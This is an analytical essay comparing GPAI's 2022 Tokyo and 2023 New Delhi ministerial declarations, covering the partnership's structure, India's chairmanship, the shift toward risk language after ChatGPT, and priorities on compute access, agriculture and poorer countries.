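# The GPAI ministerial declarations of Tokyo (2022) and New Delhi (2023) compared

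## GPAI, its rotating chair and the two declarations

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is an intergovernmental body in which governments and independent experts work together on the responsible use of AI. Canada and France proposed it in 2018, and it started work in June 2020 with a secretariat at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based organisation of mostly high-income democracies. GPAI's ministers adopted their first joint declaration in Tokyo on 22 November 2022 and their second in New Delhi on 13 December 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT eight days after the Tokyo declaration, so the two texts show what much the same group of governments agreed to say about AI just before that release and about a year after it.

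### What GPAI was in 2022 and 2023

Neither declaration is legally binding. Under GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), which ministers revised at the Tokyo meeting, membership creates no rights or obligations under domestic or international law. A member can leave by sending a letter. The only real sanction is expulsion, which requires a review and then a two-thirds vote of ministers. The review tests whether the member is acting consistently with the OECD AI Principles, the values in the OECD's 2019 Recommendation on AI, not whether it has kept the promises in a ministerial declaration. The declarations are therefore best read as statements of political intent, and the main consequence of ignoring them is embarrassment.

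GPAI's members also confined it to applying AI and putting the OECD AI Principles into practice, rather than "developing high-level AI norms or policy", and they excluded national defence from its remit. They expected mostly practical outputs, such as reports, tools and datasets from the expert groups, plus an annual report. They did not list declarations among these outputs. The closest basis for them is a line allowing ministers to issue public statements or recommendations "when appropriate", drawing on the experts' work. GPAI's founders did not plan for texts like the Tokyo and New Delhi declarations to contain detailed regulatory commitments.

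The GPAI Council had authority over the partnership and met in two formats. Ministers or their deputies met once a year as the Ministerial Council, which adopted both declarations. Officials met three times a year as the Executive Council, which approved budgets and work plans, appointed experts and vetted membership applications. Members voted only if at least one of them objected, and most decisions then needed a two-thirds majority. A declaration could therefore in principle have passed despite a minority's objections.

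The other half of the partnership was the Multistakeholder Experts Group (MEG), whose experts came from research, industry, civil society, trade unions and international organisations. Each member government could nominate up to three experts, and other people could nominate themselves. Experts served unpaid for three years, as individuals, so one nominated by France did not speak for France. The rules capped the group at six times the number of members, or 174 experts for a partnership of 29.

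The experts proposed and carried out the projects in working groups on four themes. *GPAI Summit 2022 to be Held in Japan* (2022), from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), lists these as responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Publicly funded Expert Support Centres helped the experts. In October 2023 there were two, in Paris and Montreal, according to Alan Paic, the head of GPAI's Secretariat, in a session transcribed in Digital Watch's *GPAI* (2023). The chairs of the Council and the MEG jointly led a Steering Committee, where governments and experts met.

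The OECD was a permanent observer at GPAI's meetings and hosted its Secretariat, which organised Council meetings and kept the official correspondence. But the Secretariat had to stay out of the substance of the experts' work, and every GPAI publication was supposed to carry a disclaimer that GPAI was a separate entity whose opinions were not the OECD's. The OECD hosted the Secretariat under a three-way agreement with Canada and France. According to a concept note on the partnership's future (GPAI, 2024), that agreement was due to end in December 2023, the month ministers met in New Delhi. The members merged GPAI with the OECD's own AI work in 2024.

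### Three chairs at a time

Three members chaired the Council together, each in a different one-year role. The Lead Chair ran the meetings and spoke for GPAI in public. The next year's Lead Chair assisted as Incoming Support Chair, and the previous year's assisted as Outgoing Support Chair. A country that won one election therefore held a role for three years. India was Incoming Support Chair in 2023, Lead Chair in 2024 and Outgoing Support Chair in 2025.

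Formally, the Lead Chair hosted the annual summit and the ministerial meeting "unless otherwise agreed". In practice, the summit came at the changeover, and the Incoming Support Chair hosted it and took over as Lead Chair. The Paris summit of November 2021 ended Canada's term as the first Council Chair, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne attends the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Paris Summit* (2021), and France led in 2022. Japan hosted in Tokyo in November 2022 and led in 2023. India hosted in New Delhi in December 2023 and led in 2024. In the version of his opening speech on PMINDIA, the prime minister's website, Prime Minister Narendra Modi greeted Japan's representative, Hiroshi Yoshida, as the "Outgoing Chair of GPAI" and looked forward to India presiding "next year".

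Because of this timing, ministers used each declaration to thank one chair and support the next one's plans. In the Tokyo Declaration (GPAI, 2022), they thanked France for its leadership in 2022 (paragraph 5) and supported Japan's plans for 2023 (paragraph 13). In the New Delhi Declaration (GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration*, 2023), they thanked Japan for 2023 (paragraph 4) and supported India's plans for 2024 (paragraph 7).

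Japan's year as Lead Chair therefore fell between the Tokyo declaration, which set out its programme, and the New Delhi declaration, which reviewed it. The review does not match the programme very well. In Tokyo, ministers endorsed the aim of "a resilient society through AI deployment and empowerment of citizens". A year later, they credited Japan with strengthening GPAI as a diverse and inclusive initiative but did not mention a resilient society.

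The differences between the Tokyo and New Delhi declarations may partly reflect their hosts, Japan and India. Each host had spent the previous year as Incoming Support Chair, a post that came with the right to propose the experts' themes for the year ahead, so India had a formal role in shaping GPAI's agenda well before it took the lead. But during Japan's year as chair, ChatGPT also spread around the world, the G7 countries launched the Hiroshima AI Process, and governments at a summit in Britain agreed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. Only one ministerial declaration precedes these events and only one follows them, so a new phrase in the New Delhi Declaration could reflect India's preferences, the events of 2023 or both. Attributing a phrase to India is safest where ministers did so themselves, as in paragraph 7.

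### India's election and when its chairmanship began

India won its place in the rotation shortly before the Tokyo summit. It received more than two thirds of the first-preference votes, according to a statement by India's Ministry of Electronics and IT reported in Outlook Business' *India To Take Over Chair Of Global Partnership On AI For 2022-23* (2022). This was comfortably more than the simple majority required by the rules that GPAI approved the same week. Canada and the United States came next and took the two additional government seats on the Steering Committee.

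Much of the Indian coverage got the date of the chairmanship wrong. Outlook Business reported in its headline that India was taking over the chair for 2022–23, and the ministry described a "symbolic takeover from France". On the day ministers adopted the Tokyo Declaration, Kamat (2022) also wrote in *India takes over as Council Chair of Global Partnership on AI* that India had "assumed the Chair".

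India became Incoming Support Chair in November 2022. Japan succeeded France as Lead Chair, as METI had announced a month earlier. In paragraph 13 of the Tokyo text, ministers confirmed this by welcoming "the election of India as Incoming Chair for 2023" and naming Japan as Lead Chair for the same year. Even the Outlook Business article correctly lists Japan as Lead Council Chair and India as Incoming Council Chair further down, among the Steering Committee seats. The Indian government's own page, Digital India's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*, now correctly lists India as Incoming Chair in 2023, Lead Chair in 2024 and Outgoing Chair in 2025.

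It is easy to date the start of India's chairmanship to November 2022 by mistake, because "Incoming Chair" sounds like a country about to take over within days, when in GPAI the role lasted a year. Readers who do so will take the New Delhi Declaration for a report on India's year in charge, when that year was only beginning. In paragraph 10, ministers praised India's work during 2023 as Incoming Support Chair.

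### How ministers adopted the two texts

The Tokyo meeting was the Council's fourth session, held at GPAI's third annual summit, the first in Asia. Ayano Kunimitsu, a parliamentary vice-minister, chaired the ministerial meeting for Japan. The Japanese Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of GPAI Summit 2022* (2022) reports that the members attending were 24 countries and the European Union, and describes the outcome as the first ministers' declaration of a GPAI summit. The OECD's *GPAI Declarations*, which lists the texts the Council has adopted, also starts with Tokyo. The Tokyo ministers therefore had no earlier declaration to use as a model. The ministers in New Delhi could use the Tokyo text, and the second paragraph of their declaration refers back to the meeting in Japan.

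The partnership had 29 members in New Delhi, having grown by the four countries that ministers had welcomed in Tokyo. All 29 took part and adopted the declaration unanimously, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, India's minister of state for electronics and IT, told reporters in an agency story carried as Rediff's *Global Partnership on AI Adopts New Delhi Declaration* (2023). The Council meeting lasted four and a half hours according to Chandrasekhar and about five according to The Assam Tribune's *GPAI member countries adopt New Delhi Declaration on AI, its responsible use* (2023), though its length is weak evidence of how hard anyone argued. The rules required only a two-thirds majority. Unanimity fits the cautious drafting of some passages, such as the promise in paragraph 3 to develop regulations and standards "as appropriate".

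Both host governments described their declarations a little more generously than the wording allows. The Japanese ministry said that members had welcomed the promotion of "a resilient and peaceful society" through AI. In paragraph 13 of the declaration, however, ministers supported Japan's intention to promote a resilient society, while "peaceful" comes from a general commitment to democracy in paragraph 3. Chandrasekhar spoke of GPAI members creating applications together in healthcare and agriculture. The New Delhi Declaration has a long paragraph on agriculture but does not mention healthcare.

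| | Tokyo Declaration | New Delhi Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Formal title | GPAI Ministers' Declaration 2022 | 2023 Ministerial Declaration |
| Date | 22 November 2022 | 13 December 2023 |
| Place | Tokyo, Japan | New Delhi, India |
| Paragraphs | 13 | 14 |
| Words (numbered paragraphs only) | 457 | 896 |
| Members taking part | 25 (24 countries and the EU) | 29 (28 countries and the EU) |
| Lead Chair in the year under review | France | Japan |
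| Incoming Support Chair, and host | Japan | India |
| Outgoing Support Chair | Canada | France |
| Lead Chair for the year ahead | Japan | India |

The New Delhi Declaration is almost twice as long as the Tokyo Declaration but has only one more paragraph, and the extra length is spread unevenly. The longest paragraph in the Tokyo Declaration, on the work of the experts, has 59 words. The longest in the New Delhi Declaration, on the benefits and risks of advanced AI systems, has 142, close to a third of the entire Tokyo text. The next longest are on India's plans for 2024, at 101 words, and agriculture, at 91.

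### Other declarations from New Delhi

Several declarations from New Delhi have similar names. Heads of state and government issued the G20 New Delhi Leaders' Declaration at their summit in September 2023, and GPAI's ministers mentioned it in paragraph 12 of their own declaration three months later. GPAI produced a further declaration at an extra Council meeting in New Delhi on 3 July 2024, in which ministers announced the integrated partnership with the OECD, according to the Press Information Bureau's *6th meeting of the GPAI Ministerial Council held on 3rd July 2024* (2024). The New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact, a nonbinding text from the AI Impact Summit of February 2026, had many more backers. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counts 88 countries and international organisations, while CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration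 on inclusive and cooperative* (2026) counts more than 90.

GPAI's Council also met in New Delhi alongside that summit, on 20 February 2026, but the document its co-chairs, Singapore and Korea, issued afterwards is a summary of the discussion (GPAI, 2026).

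## Generative AI and the language on risk

GPAI's Tokyo Declaration does not contain the words "risk" or "generative". A year later, the longest paragraph of the New Delhi Declaration is about the benefits and risks of advanced AI systems. The obvious reason for the change is the release of ChatGPT between the two declarations. According to Rediff Money's *Global AI Partnership Adopts New Delhi Declaration* (2023), Chandrasekhar told reporters in New Delhi that the world of AI had changed in a "deep tectonic manner" in the previous 12 months, though he did not name ChatGPT.

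The counts below cover the numbered paragraphs of both texts. They include "risk-proportionate" under "risk" but do not include "safeguarding" under "safe".

| Word or phrase | Tokyo Declaration | New Delhi Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| risk, risks | 0 | 5 |
| generative | 0 | 1 |
| safe, safety | 0 | 2 |
| secure, security | 0 | 3 |
| human rights | 0 | 2 |
| intellectual property | 0 | 3 |
| trustworthy | 1 | 7 |
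| unlawful | 1 | 0 |
| irresponsible | 1 | 0 |

The word "risk" appears five times in the New Delhi declaration and never in the Tokyo one. The New Delhi text is longer, but length alone would not explain the difference. Two of the uses are in paragraph 6, two are in paragraph 8, and the last describes farm applications in paragraph 9. In each case, ministers mention a benefit of AI in the same sentence.

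### From misuse to risk

Paragraph 4 is the only sentence about harm in the Tokyo Declaration. In it, ministers opposed "unlawful and irresponsible use of artificial intelligence and other technologies" and added that such use was not in line with their shared values. Japan's communications ministry (総務省) listed this opposition as one of three main points of agreement in its slides on the summit, *GPAIサミット2022について* (2022).

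In Tokyo, ministers did not say whose use of AI they had in mind. The G7's digital ministers were more explicit five months later, also under a Japanese chair. Their *Ministerial Declaration* of 30 April 2023 opposed the "misuse and abuse of AI" to undermine democratic values, suppress free expression and threaten human rights, which sounds like a description of repressive governments. The Tokyo sentence may also have referred to such governments, though it is loose enough to cover ordinary criminals too.

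The Tokyo ministers attributed harm from AI to users' misuse of it. If misuse is the only cause, governments can respond by condemning or punishing the user, and they have little reason to examine how a company built the system.

In paragraph 6 of the New Delhi Declaration, ministers acknowledged the need to mitigate risks "arising from the development, deployment, and use" of advanced AI systems. The declaration does not contain the Tokyo sentence or anything like it. Adding development and deployment matters because a system can do harm without any misuse. For example, a chatbot can give false medical advice to someone who asked an honest question, and a company can lawfully replace its translators with software. If some of the risk comes from the way developers build a system, governments have a reason to set conditions before its release.

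The New Delhi declaration covers more kinds of harm than the Tokyo declaration, but in it ministers do not object to anyone's conduct. It uses "recognised" and "acknowledged" where the Tokyo declaration used "opposed", and it does not mention developers or companies.

The ministers came closest to a promise in paragraph 3, where they committed to "continue to work within our respective jurisdictions" on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including through regulation as appropriate. The word "continue" makes this promise easy to keep, because governments could carry on with their existing AI policies and those without an AI law did not have to write one.

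Paragraph 8 comes a little closer to joint rules. Ministers supported collaboratively developing "risk management frameworks and governance mechanisms" and ensuring robust protection of rights, safety and security. But the paragraph lists these frameworks alongside knowledge, skills and infrastructure, and the stated purpose is to help countries, including poorer ones, make good use of AI. It reads more like a plan for training and advice than for shared regulation.

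### The concerns in paragraph 6

Ministers listed five concerns about advanced AI, without ranking them or proposing a remedy for any.

The New Delhi declaration's list of risks begins with misinformation and disinformation. Disinformation is deliberate, so the Tokyo declaration's sentence on irresponsible use arguably covered it already. Misinformation also includes unintended falsehoods, such as the facts that chatbots invent.

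Ministers next mention unemployment, in a single word, two sentences after praising AI's potential to generate jobs. GPAI's own experts wanted much more on this, and complained in *Generative AI, Jobs, and Policy Response* (2023) that policy agendas were missing a conversation about generative AI and work. They were particularly interested in the "Big Unknown", the brief's term for a large group of workers whose future depends on decisions that nobody has made yet.

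The third concern is "lack of transparency and fairness". Ministers did not specify whether they wanted transparency about training data, about how a system reaches its outputs, or about whether a person is dealing with a machine. The declaration does not use the words "bias" or "discrimination", and the mention of fairness is its closest reference to the problem of biased systems.

The fourth is the protection of intellectual property and personal data. It is unclear whether ministers meant the intellectual property of writers and artists, whose work developers use to train models, or that of companies that own models and datasets. They probably meant both, because in paragraph 7 they attached intellectual property protections to the sharing of datasets, algorithms and software.

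The last item on the list, threats to human rights and democratic values, is the broadest and the closest to the "shared values" of the Tokyo sentence. GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023), published a month earlier, was more concrete. It discussed facial recognition and warned that systems for policing crime could also be used against peaceful protesters.

Ministers then added a need for equitable access to resources, which concerns who can build AI more than the effects of AI.

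### Generative AI as a subject for projects

The term "generative AI" appears once in the New Delhi Declaration, in the last sentence of paragraph 6. Ministers stressed GPAI's role in addressing "contemporary AI issues, including generative AI, through applied AI projects", but did not propose rules for generative AI.

This suited GPAI's remit, which excluded high-level norms, and it was also the job the G7 had already given the partnership. In April 2023, the G7's digital ministers suggested that the OECD analyse policy on generative AI and that GPAI "conduct relevant practical projects". The G7's leaders repeated the suggestion at Hiroshima in May.

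Before ChatGPT was released, GPAI's experts gave ministers at the Tokyo summit an annual report that described foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind such tools, as "very opaque" and "weakly controllable". The experts warned of misinformation campaigns and criminal fraud, and raised questions of liability and intellectual property. They also pointed out that legislation could take many years, as with the EU's data protection regulation, which was first proposed in 2011 and took effect in 2018. In the Tokyo Declaration, ministers welcomed the report and took note of its recommendations, but they did not mention generative AI or repeat its warnings.

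ChatGPT changed the experts' plans. According to the experts' 2023 annual report, GPAI's American members asked Inma Martinez, who chaired the Multistakeholder Experts Group, for a quick analysis of how generative AI would add to the challenges of AI. The experts held a town hall with member governments on 15 May 2023, where governments asked about gaps in existing regulation, threats to democracy, copyright, personal data and how to tell AI-generated content from human work.

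In September, 80 people from 18 countries attended a two-day workshop in Montreal. The organisers planned two tracks on generative AI and other advances, and one on climate change, but cancelled the climate track because too few people wanted to join. By November the experts had drawn up 25 projects for 2024, five of them with generative AI or generative models in the title. The broadest of the five, on the safety and assurance of generative AI, still needed the Council's approval in New Delhi. Much of the experts' work on generative AI at that point was therefore still meetings and plans.

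Their proposal on detection tools was much more definite. *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2023) argued in July that developers should have to demonstrate a reliable way to detect a new model's output before releasing the model. The public would then get a free tool for checking whether the model had produced all or part of a given text or image. The 16 authors were GPAI experts and invited specialists, including the prominent AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio.

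Knott and colleagues described several ways for a developer to identify its model's output. The developer could hide a statistical pattern, or watermark, in everything the model produces, look for statistical features that distinguish the model's writing, or log all outputs and search the log as a plagiarism checker would. As a precedent, they cited OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019, when researchers tested detectors before the full model came out. The detectors were around 95% accurate for texts of about 200 words, but as low as 74% for versions of the model adapted to a particular subject.

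Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2023) published a revised version, *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms as a condition for public release*, in a journal on 28 October 2023, about six weeks before the New Delhi meeting. They called for a law requiring a detection mechanism for any foundation model intended for public use. Their reasoning shows why the move from misuse to risk matters in practice. A law can oblige people who spread AI-generated content to label it, but those most likely to cause harm will ignore the law. As models improve, their output also becomes harder to recognise from the content alone. Detection is therefore the developer's responsibility, because its reliability depends on how the developer sets up the model.

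The proposal has weaknesses, several of which Knott and colleagues acknowledged. Paraphrasing software can defeat watermarks, evaders will adapt to each new detector, and the rule is hard to enforce on open-source models that anyone can copy and modify. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still cites the journal article, close to a 2024 paper on using generative AI to remove watermarks.

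Ministers took up none of this in New Delhi and did not mention detection, watermarks or labels. Some of GPAI's experts wanted a law on generative AI, but the ministers offered projects instead. The ministers were not obliged to follow either paper, since both expressed their authors' personal opinions and not GPAI's position.

### Bletchley and the July 2024 declaration

Six weeks before New Delhi, 28 countries and the EU agreed a much more alarming text in Britain, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They focused on "frontier" AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, and saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They distinguished intentional misuse from problems of control, in which a system does not act as humans intend, and were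 especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

GPAI's ministers produced a longer list of their own at an extra meeting in New Delhi in July 2024. The list, in paragraph 2 of the meeting's declaration (GPAI, 2024), starts with safety, security and "potential malicious uses".

| Concern | New Delhi Declaration, December 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | GPAI declaration, July 2024 |
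|---|---|---|---|
| False or deceptive content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jobs | Unemployment | Employment, in passing | "Transforming the future of work" |
| Transparency and fairness | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Personal data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intellectual property | Yes | No | Yes |
| Human rights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Democratic values | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bias | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deliberate misuse in general | No | Yes | Yes |
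| Loss of control | No | Yes | No |
| Cybersecurity and biotechnology | No | Yes | No |
| Catastrophic harm | No | Yes | No |
| Children's wellbeing | No | No | Yes |
| Environment | No | No | Yes |

The New Delhi list addresses harms from the everyday commercial use of AI, and it includes intellectual property, which the Bletchley Declaration omits. The Bletchley Declaration probably leaves out democratic values because China, which was not a member of GPAI, signed it.

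It is harder to explain why the New Delhi Declaration does not mention catastrophic harm. Eighteen of GPAI's 29 members, including India, Japan and the United States, had accepted the Bletchley wording, and ministers in New Delhi acknowledged the Bletchley Declaration by name. They may have preferred to leave frontier safety to the new series of AI safety summits. The 11 members who had not been at Bletchley may have been less convinced, or India, as host, may have wanted a text about more immediate problems. The wording is consistent with all three explanations.

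The Bletchley governments also gave developers of frontier AI a "particularly strong responsibility" for ensuring its safety, including through testing. GPAI's ministers assigned developers no such responsibility in December 2023 or July 2024.

By July 2024, GPAI's ministers had added bias, children, the environment and digital divides to their concerns, and had replaced "unemployment" with milder language about a change in the future of work. Their declaration that month no longer mentioned generative AI, referring instead to "advanced AI systems". At Belgrade later that year, they wrote of mitigating risks "across the AI system lifecycle", so they kept the idea that risk can begin with development even after dropping the reference to generative AI.

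### What ministers told the press

Indian ministers described the New Delhi text as more ambitious than it was. The day before the summit, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's IT minister, said the declaration would advance talks on global regulatory frameworks for AI (Das, 2023, *India seeks consensus in GPAI Summit talks*). He also said it would propose a model like digital public infrastructure, India's term for shared systems, such as digital identity and payments, on which others can build services.

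Neither prediction held up well. The New Delhi Declaration does not mention digital public infrastructure, and the word "infrastructure" appears only in paragraph 8's list of things countries need. The declaration does mention regulation, but leaves members to develop it at home. India did get the statement "agreed to by everyone" that Vaishnaw told Das it wanted. The need for unanimous support may be why the rest was left out, although no draft is available to confirm this.

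*GPAI adopts New Delhi declaration on artificial intelligence* (Jain, 2023) reports that Chandrasekhar said after the adoption that GPAI would be at the "front and centre" of shaping the future of governance. This has some basis in paragraph 13 of the declaration, where ministers wanted GPAI to play a key role in global cooperation on governance. But that is an ambition for the organisation and creates no rules.

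Press coverage went further than the declaration, which contains no global framework for AI trust and safety. A Press Trust of India story carried by Rediff Money opened with a pledge to "create a global governance framework for safe and trusted AI". An editorial in The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, credited the declaration with creating an international framework on AI trust and safety.

Part of the trouble was that some reporters lacked access to the declaration. Jain wrote in the Deccan Herald that it was not yet public and that the newspaper had been unable to see it. Lack of access does not excuse all the coverage, because the Rediff Money story reproduces paragraph 3 further down, including the commitment to work within members' respective jurisdictions.

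Chandrasekhar himself had a good argument against leaving regulation to each country. In remarks reported by The Tribune, he said that strict rules in India achieve little if the perpetrator, the victim and the crime are each in a different jurisdiction. Paragraph 3 does not address this problem. He expected GPAI to set broad principles and guardrails over the next few months, possibly at a mid-term meeting. Ministers met in July 2024, but their declaration contains no guardrails.

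### New concern or borrowed wording

The change between Tokyo and New Delhi can be read as governments becoming aware of the risks of AI. Their behaviour during 2023 supports this reading. The United States asked the experts to change course, and several worries governments raised at the May town hall reappear in paragraph 6.

The New Delhi wording, however, seems to come largely from the G7. By April 2023, the G7's digital ministers had written about disinformation, transparency, intellectual property, personal data, human rights and democratic values in connection with AI. Of the concerns in the New Delhi list, their text omitted only unemployment and fairness in AI. On 30 October, the G7 leaders' *Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (2023) called for "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI systems" that would maximise benefits while mitigating risks. GPAI's ministers used nearly the same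 phrases in paragraphs 3 and 6, but they were less direct about generative AI, which the G7 leaders had singled out in their opening sentence.

GPAI took part in the September meeting at which the G7's digital ministers discussed generative AI and endorsed an OECD report on its risks, so it was not merely copying from outside. Most plausibly, the members' concern was genuine, but they had already expressed it elsewhere by December. The declaration updated GPAI's language but set out nothing new for its members to do about generative AI.

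In New Delhi, ministers dropped the Tokyo sentence on misuse. Catching up does not explain the omission, because the G7's digital ministers had opposed misuse and called for risk-based regulation in the same document. Perhaps India objected to the sentence, or perhaps, as the new host, it started a new draft and thought that risks from "use" covered misuse as well.

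## Priorities: access to computing, agriculture and poorer countries

If the New Delhi Declaration was drafted afresh, that would also explain why so few of the Tokyo Declaration's priorities reappear in it. In paragraph 5 of the Tokyo text, ministers credited France's year as Lead Chair with "work on data trusts, pandemic response and climate change". (In a data trust, a trustee manages data on behalf of the people it describes.) In paragraph 13, they backed Japan's plan for a resilient society and for empowering citizens.

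Neither passage committed anyone to much. In paragraph 5, ministers praised work already under way but did not define a resilient society or name a project that might help to build one. In New Delhi, they dropped data trusts, pandemic response and Japan's plan, and added access to computing and other resources, help for low- and middle-income countries, and sustainable agriculture.

The New Delhi declaration still mentions climate change, but only in paragraph 9, on farming. There, ministers wanted AI applications that strengthen the capacity for "mitigation and adaptation to climate change", drought, flooding and other disasters. Most of the paragraph follows target 2.4 of the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, adopted by governments in 2015, almost word for word. The ministers added mitigation, meaning cuts in emissions, to the target's call for adaptation, and changed its aim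 of maintaining ecosystems to regenerating them.

Paragraph 9 of the New Delhi declaration uses "resilient" and "empowerment", as Japan's plan did, but in a different sense. "Resilient agricultural practices" is the UN's phrase, and the people to be empowered are now workers in the agricultural supply chain rather than citizens in general. The New Delhi text also treats climate more narrowly. For example, it offers no specific support for a project on electricity grids, which would have fitted the Tokyo wording.

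### Access to computing and data

According to the *Report on GPAI Sustainable Agriculture Convening* (2024) from India's IT ministry, MeitY, India proposed both new themes, sustainable agriculture and "Collaborative AI for Global Partnership", at the 2023 summit, and GPAI put them on its agenda. The second theme appears by name in paragraph 7 of the New Delhi declaration, which covers India's plans for 2024.

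Collaborative AI mostly means sharing what people need to build AI. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, which a few companies and countries own. A university without them can therefore use other people's models but can hardly develop a comparable one. Ministers supported "equitable access" to computing, high-quality and diverse datasets, algorithms, software and testbeds (facilities for trying out AI systems).

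In paragraph 7, ministers supported India's intention to promote collaboration by supporting projects aimed at promoting access to computing. They did not mention a budget, an amount of computing or anyone who would share it. The collaboration is also "among GPAI Members", so the paragraph offers little to poor countries that have not joined. Paragraph 6 is no firmer, because ministers wrote that the need for equitable access must be "considered, accounted for, or addressed", and a government can meet that requirement by only considering the need.

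Any sharing also has to comply with intellectual property and data protection law. A nonbinding declaration could not have overridden those laws, but the qualification shows how little ministers were asking of the owners. Companies may keep their models and datasets private, and hospitals still have to protect patient records. The easiest things to share under paragraph 7 are publicly funded computing, open-source software and datasets without personal information.

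India held a session on the theme at the July 2024 summit in New Delhi, aiming to find ways to overcome the global AI divide (GPAI, 2024). The panel included representatives of Nvidia, AMD, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, all of which sell chips or computing. Anirudh Suri, an investor, argued that companies with computing resources should open them to researchers and startups in the Global South, a loose term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Mathieu Marcotte, a director at GPAI's expert centre in Montreal, saw a gap between the solutions people agree on and those they carry out. He blamed political unwillingness and too little support for developing countries.

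The summit report describes no mechanism that the participants adopted. In March 2024, India's government approved the IndiaAI Mission, a $1.25 billion national programme for computing capacity, datasets, skills and startups.

Within GPAI, access became a subject for research. In the Belgrade Declaration of December 2024, GPAI's ministers promised analysis and best practices on topics including ways to bridge AI divides in "infrastructure, data, resources". By February 2026, GPAI's Council was listing "new live data on AI compute capacity" among its key projects. Such data would not itself give anyone access to computing, but it would help governments argue for a fairer distribution by showing how unequal the present one is.

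### The access charter of February 2026

India returned to the subject the same month at a larger event, the AI Impact Summit. In the summit's declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026), participants took note of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. They described it as a "voluntary and non-binding framework to promote access to foundational AI resources" that respects national laws.

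This is close to paragraph 7 of GPAI's New Delhi Declaration. Both texts promote access to the basic resources for AI and add a reminder about the law, but the charter is meant for all countries, while paragraph 7 is about GPAI's members. GPAI's ministers "support" India's intention, whereas the summit's participants only "take note" of the charter. Only 22 countries and organisations supported the charter itself, about a quarter of those that endorsed the summit declaration.

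In the podcast *Can AI Resources Be Democratized* (Singh and Garg, 2026), Saurabh Garg, the Indian official who chaired the working group responsible for the charter, traced the group's approach to India's experience with digital public infrastructure rather than to GPAI's access theme. GPAI's ministers had left digital public infrastructure out of their 2023 text. Garg's examples were Aadhaar and UPI, India's identity and payments systems, and the IndiaAI Mission.

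The working group's membership also differed from GPAI's. According to Eastern Mirror's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 to focus on democratisation of AI*, it had more than 30 members, and India chaired it with Egypt and Kenya, neither of which was in GPAI. The charter and paragraph 7 probably resemble each other because the Indian government promoted both. If India had found GPAI a good way to share computing, it would have had less reason to start again elsewhere, though a summit also offered it a much bigger audience.

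### Agriculture

Ministers called sustainable agriculture "a new thematic priority for GPAI". The subject was new to the declarations, and India gave it political backing, but GPAI's experts had already started a project on farming in February 2022, nine months before the Tokyo meeting. Inma Martinez and Daniela Rus, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the project. According to *Broad Adoption of AI by SMEs in the Agriculture and Farming Sector* (2025), the plan was to document five years of AI use in crop and animal farming on a web portal, so that independent farmers and cooperatives could see a clear return on investment.

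India followed up on the declaration in less than four months. On 3 April 2024, MeitY held an online meeting on AI and farming that drew 95 people from 24 countries. After the speeches, participants split into three 40-minute sessions on crop productivity, on markets and finance, and on climate-resilient farming. The speakers included people based in Colombia, Kenya, Malaysia and Azerbaijan, none of which belonged to GPAI at the time.

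A project in Colombia used satellite images to advise farmers on fertiliser. MeitY reported that fertiliser use in the area fell by 30%, but did not explain how this was measured. A Kenyan project combined local-language data on yields, farm boundaries and weather to help farmers make decisions. Participants also said that smallholders have little incentive to share their data, that datasets leave out indigenous knowledge, and that farmers do not get advice fast enough when the weather changes suddenly.

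A key objective was a repository of AI tools for farming that GPAI's partners could keep adding to. It would have connected the agriculture theme to Collaborative AI. However, under the heading "Outcomes", MeitY gave the numbers of attendees, breakout rooms and countries, followed by a list of organisations, but did not report a finished repository or a funded project.

Agriculture also had its own session at the July 2024 summit, where almost all the speakers were Indian. One said that CottonAce, an app that tells cotton farmers when to spray against pests, had reached about 116,000 farmers. Wadhwani AI, an Indian institute, developed the app, and MeitY had already counted it among India's existing projects in April. Sai Gole, who co-founded a farming startup, said her company had spent $2–3 million and four years on a model that covered only four datasets.

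The declaration that ministers adopted at that summit did not mention agriculture. They returned to it five months later in Belgrade, where they included it in the list of topics for analysis. It was also the last of the six key projects that the Council listed in February 2026.

GPAI does not yet seem to have done the analysis itself. *AI for inclusive and resilient agri-food systems*, a post on the OECD's AI website after the February summit, suggests that GPAI "could take next steps" and examine where AI is delivering results in farming. It points to a wide gap in adoption as a reason to do so, with nearly 96% of farmers in Australia using digital tools, compared with 12% in Chile. It also identifies data as the most consistent barrier, because there is too little and its owners do not share it widely. Participants in India's meeting had made much the same complaint two years earlier.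 GPAI has therefore kept agriculture as a topic, but mostly for discussion.

### Help for poorer countries

The Tokyo Declaration does not mention poorer countries as a group. It comes closest in paragraph 3, where ministers committed to values that underpin an "inclusive, development-oriented" society. In paragraph 8 of the New Delhi Declaration, ministers extended their support for knowledge, skills, infrastructure and policies to "low and middle-income countries", but did not say who would train whom or who would pay.

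The closest thing to a result is the AI Policy Toolkit on the Council's February 2026 list. It is meant to help economies worldwide benefit from AI, and GPAI planned to develop it with countries and regions outside its membership. The toolkit fits the "policies" part of paragraph 8 well, and perhaps the "knowledge" part, but it does not provide infrastructure.

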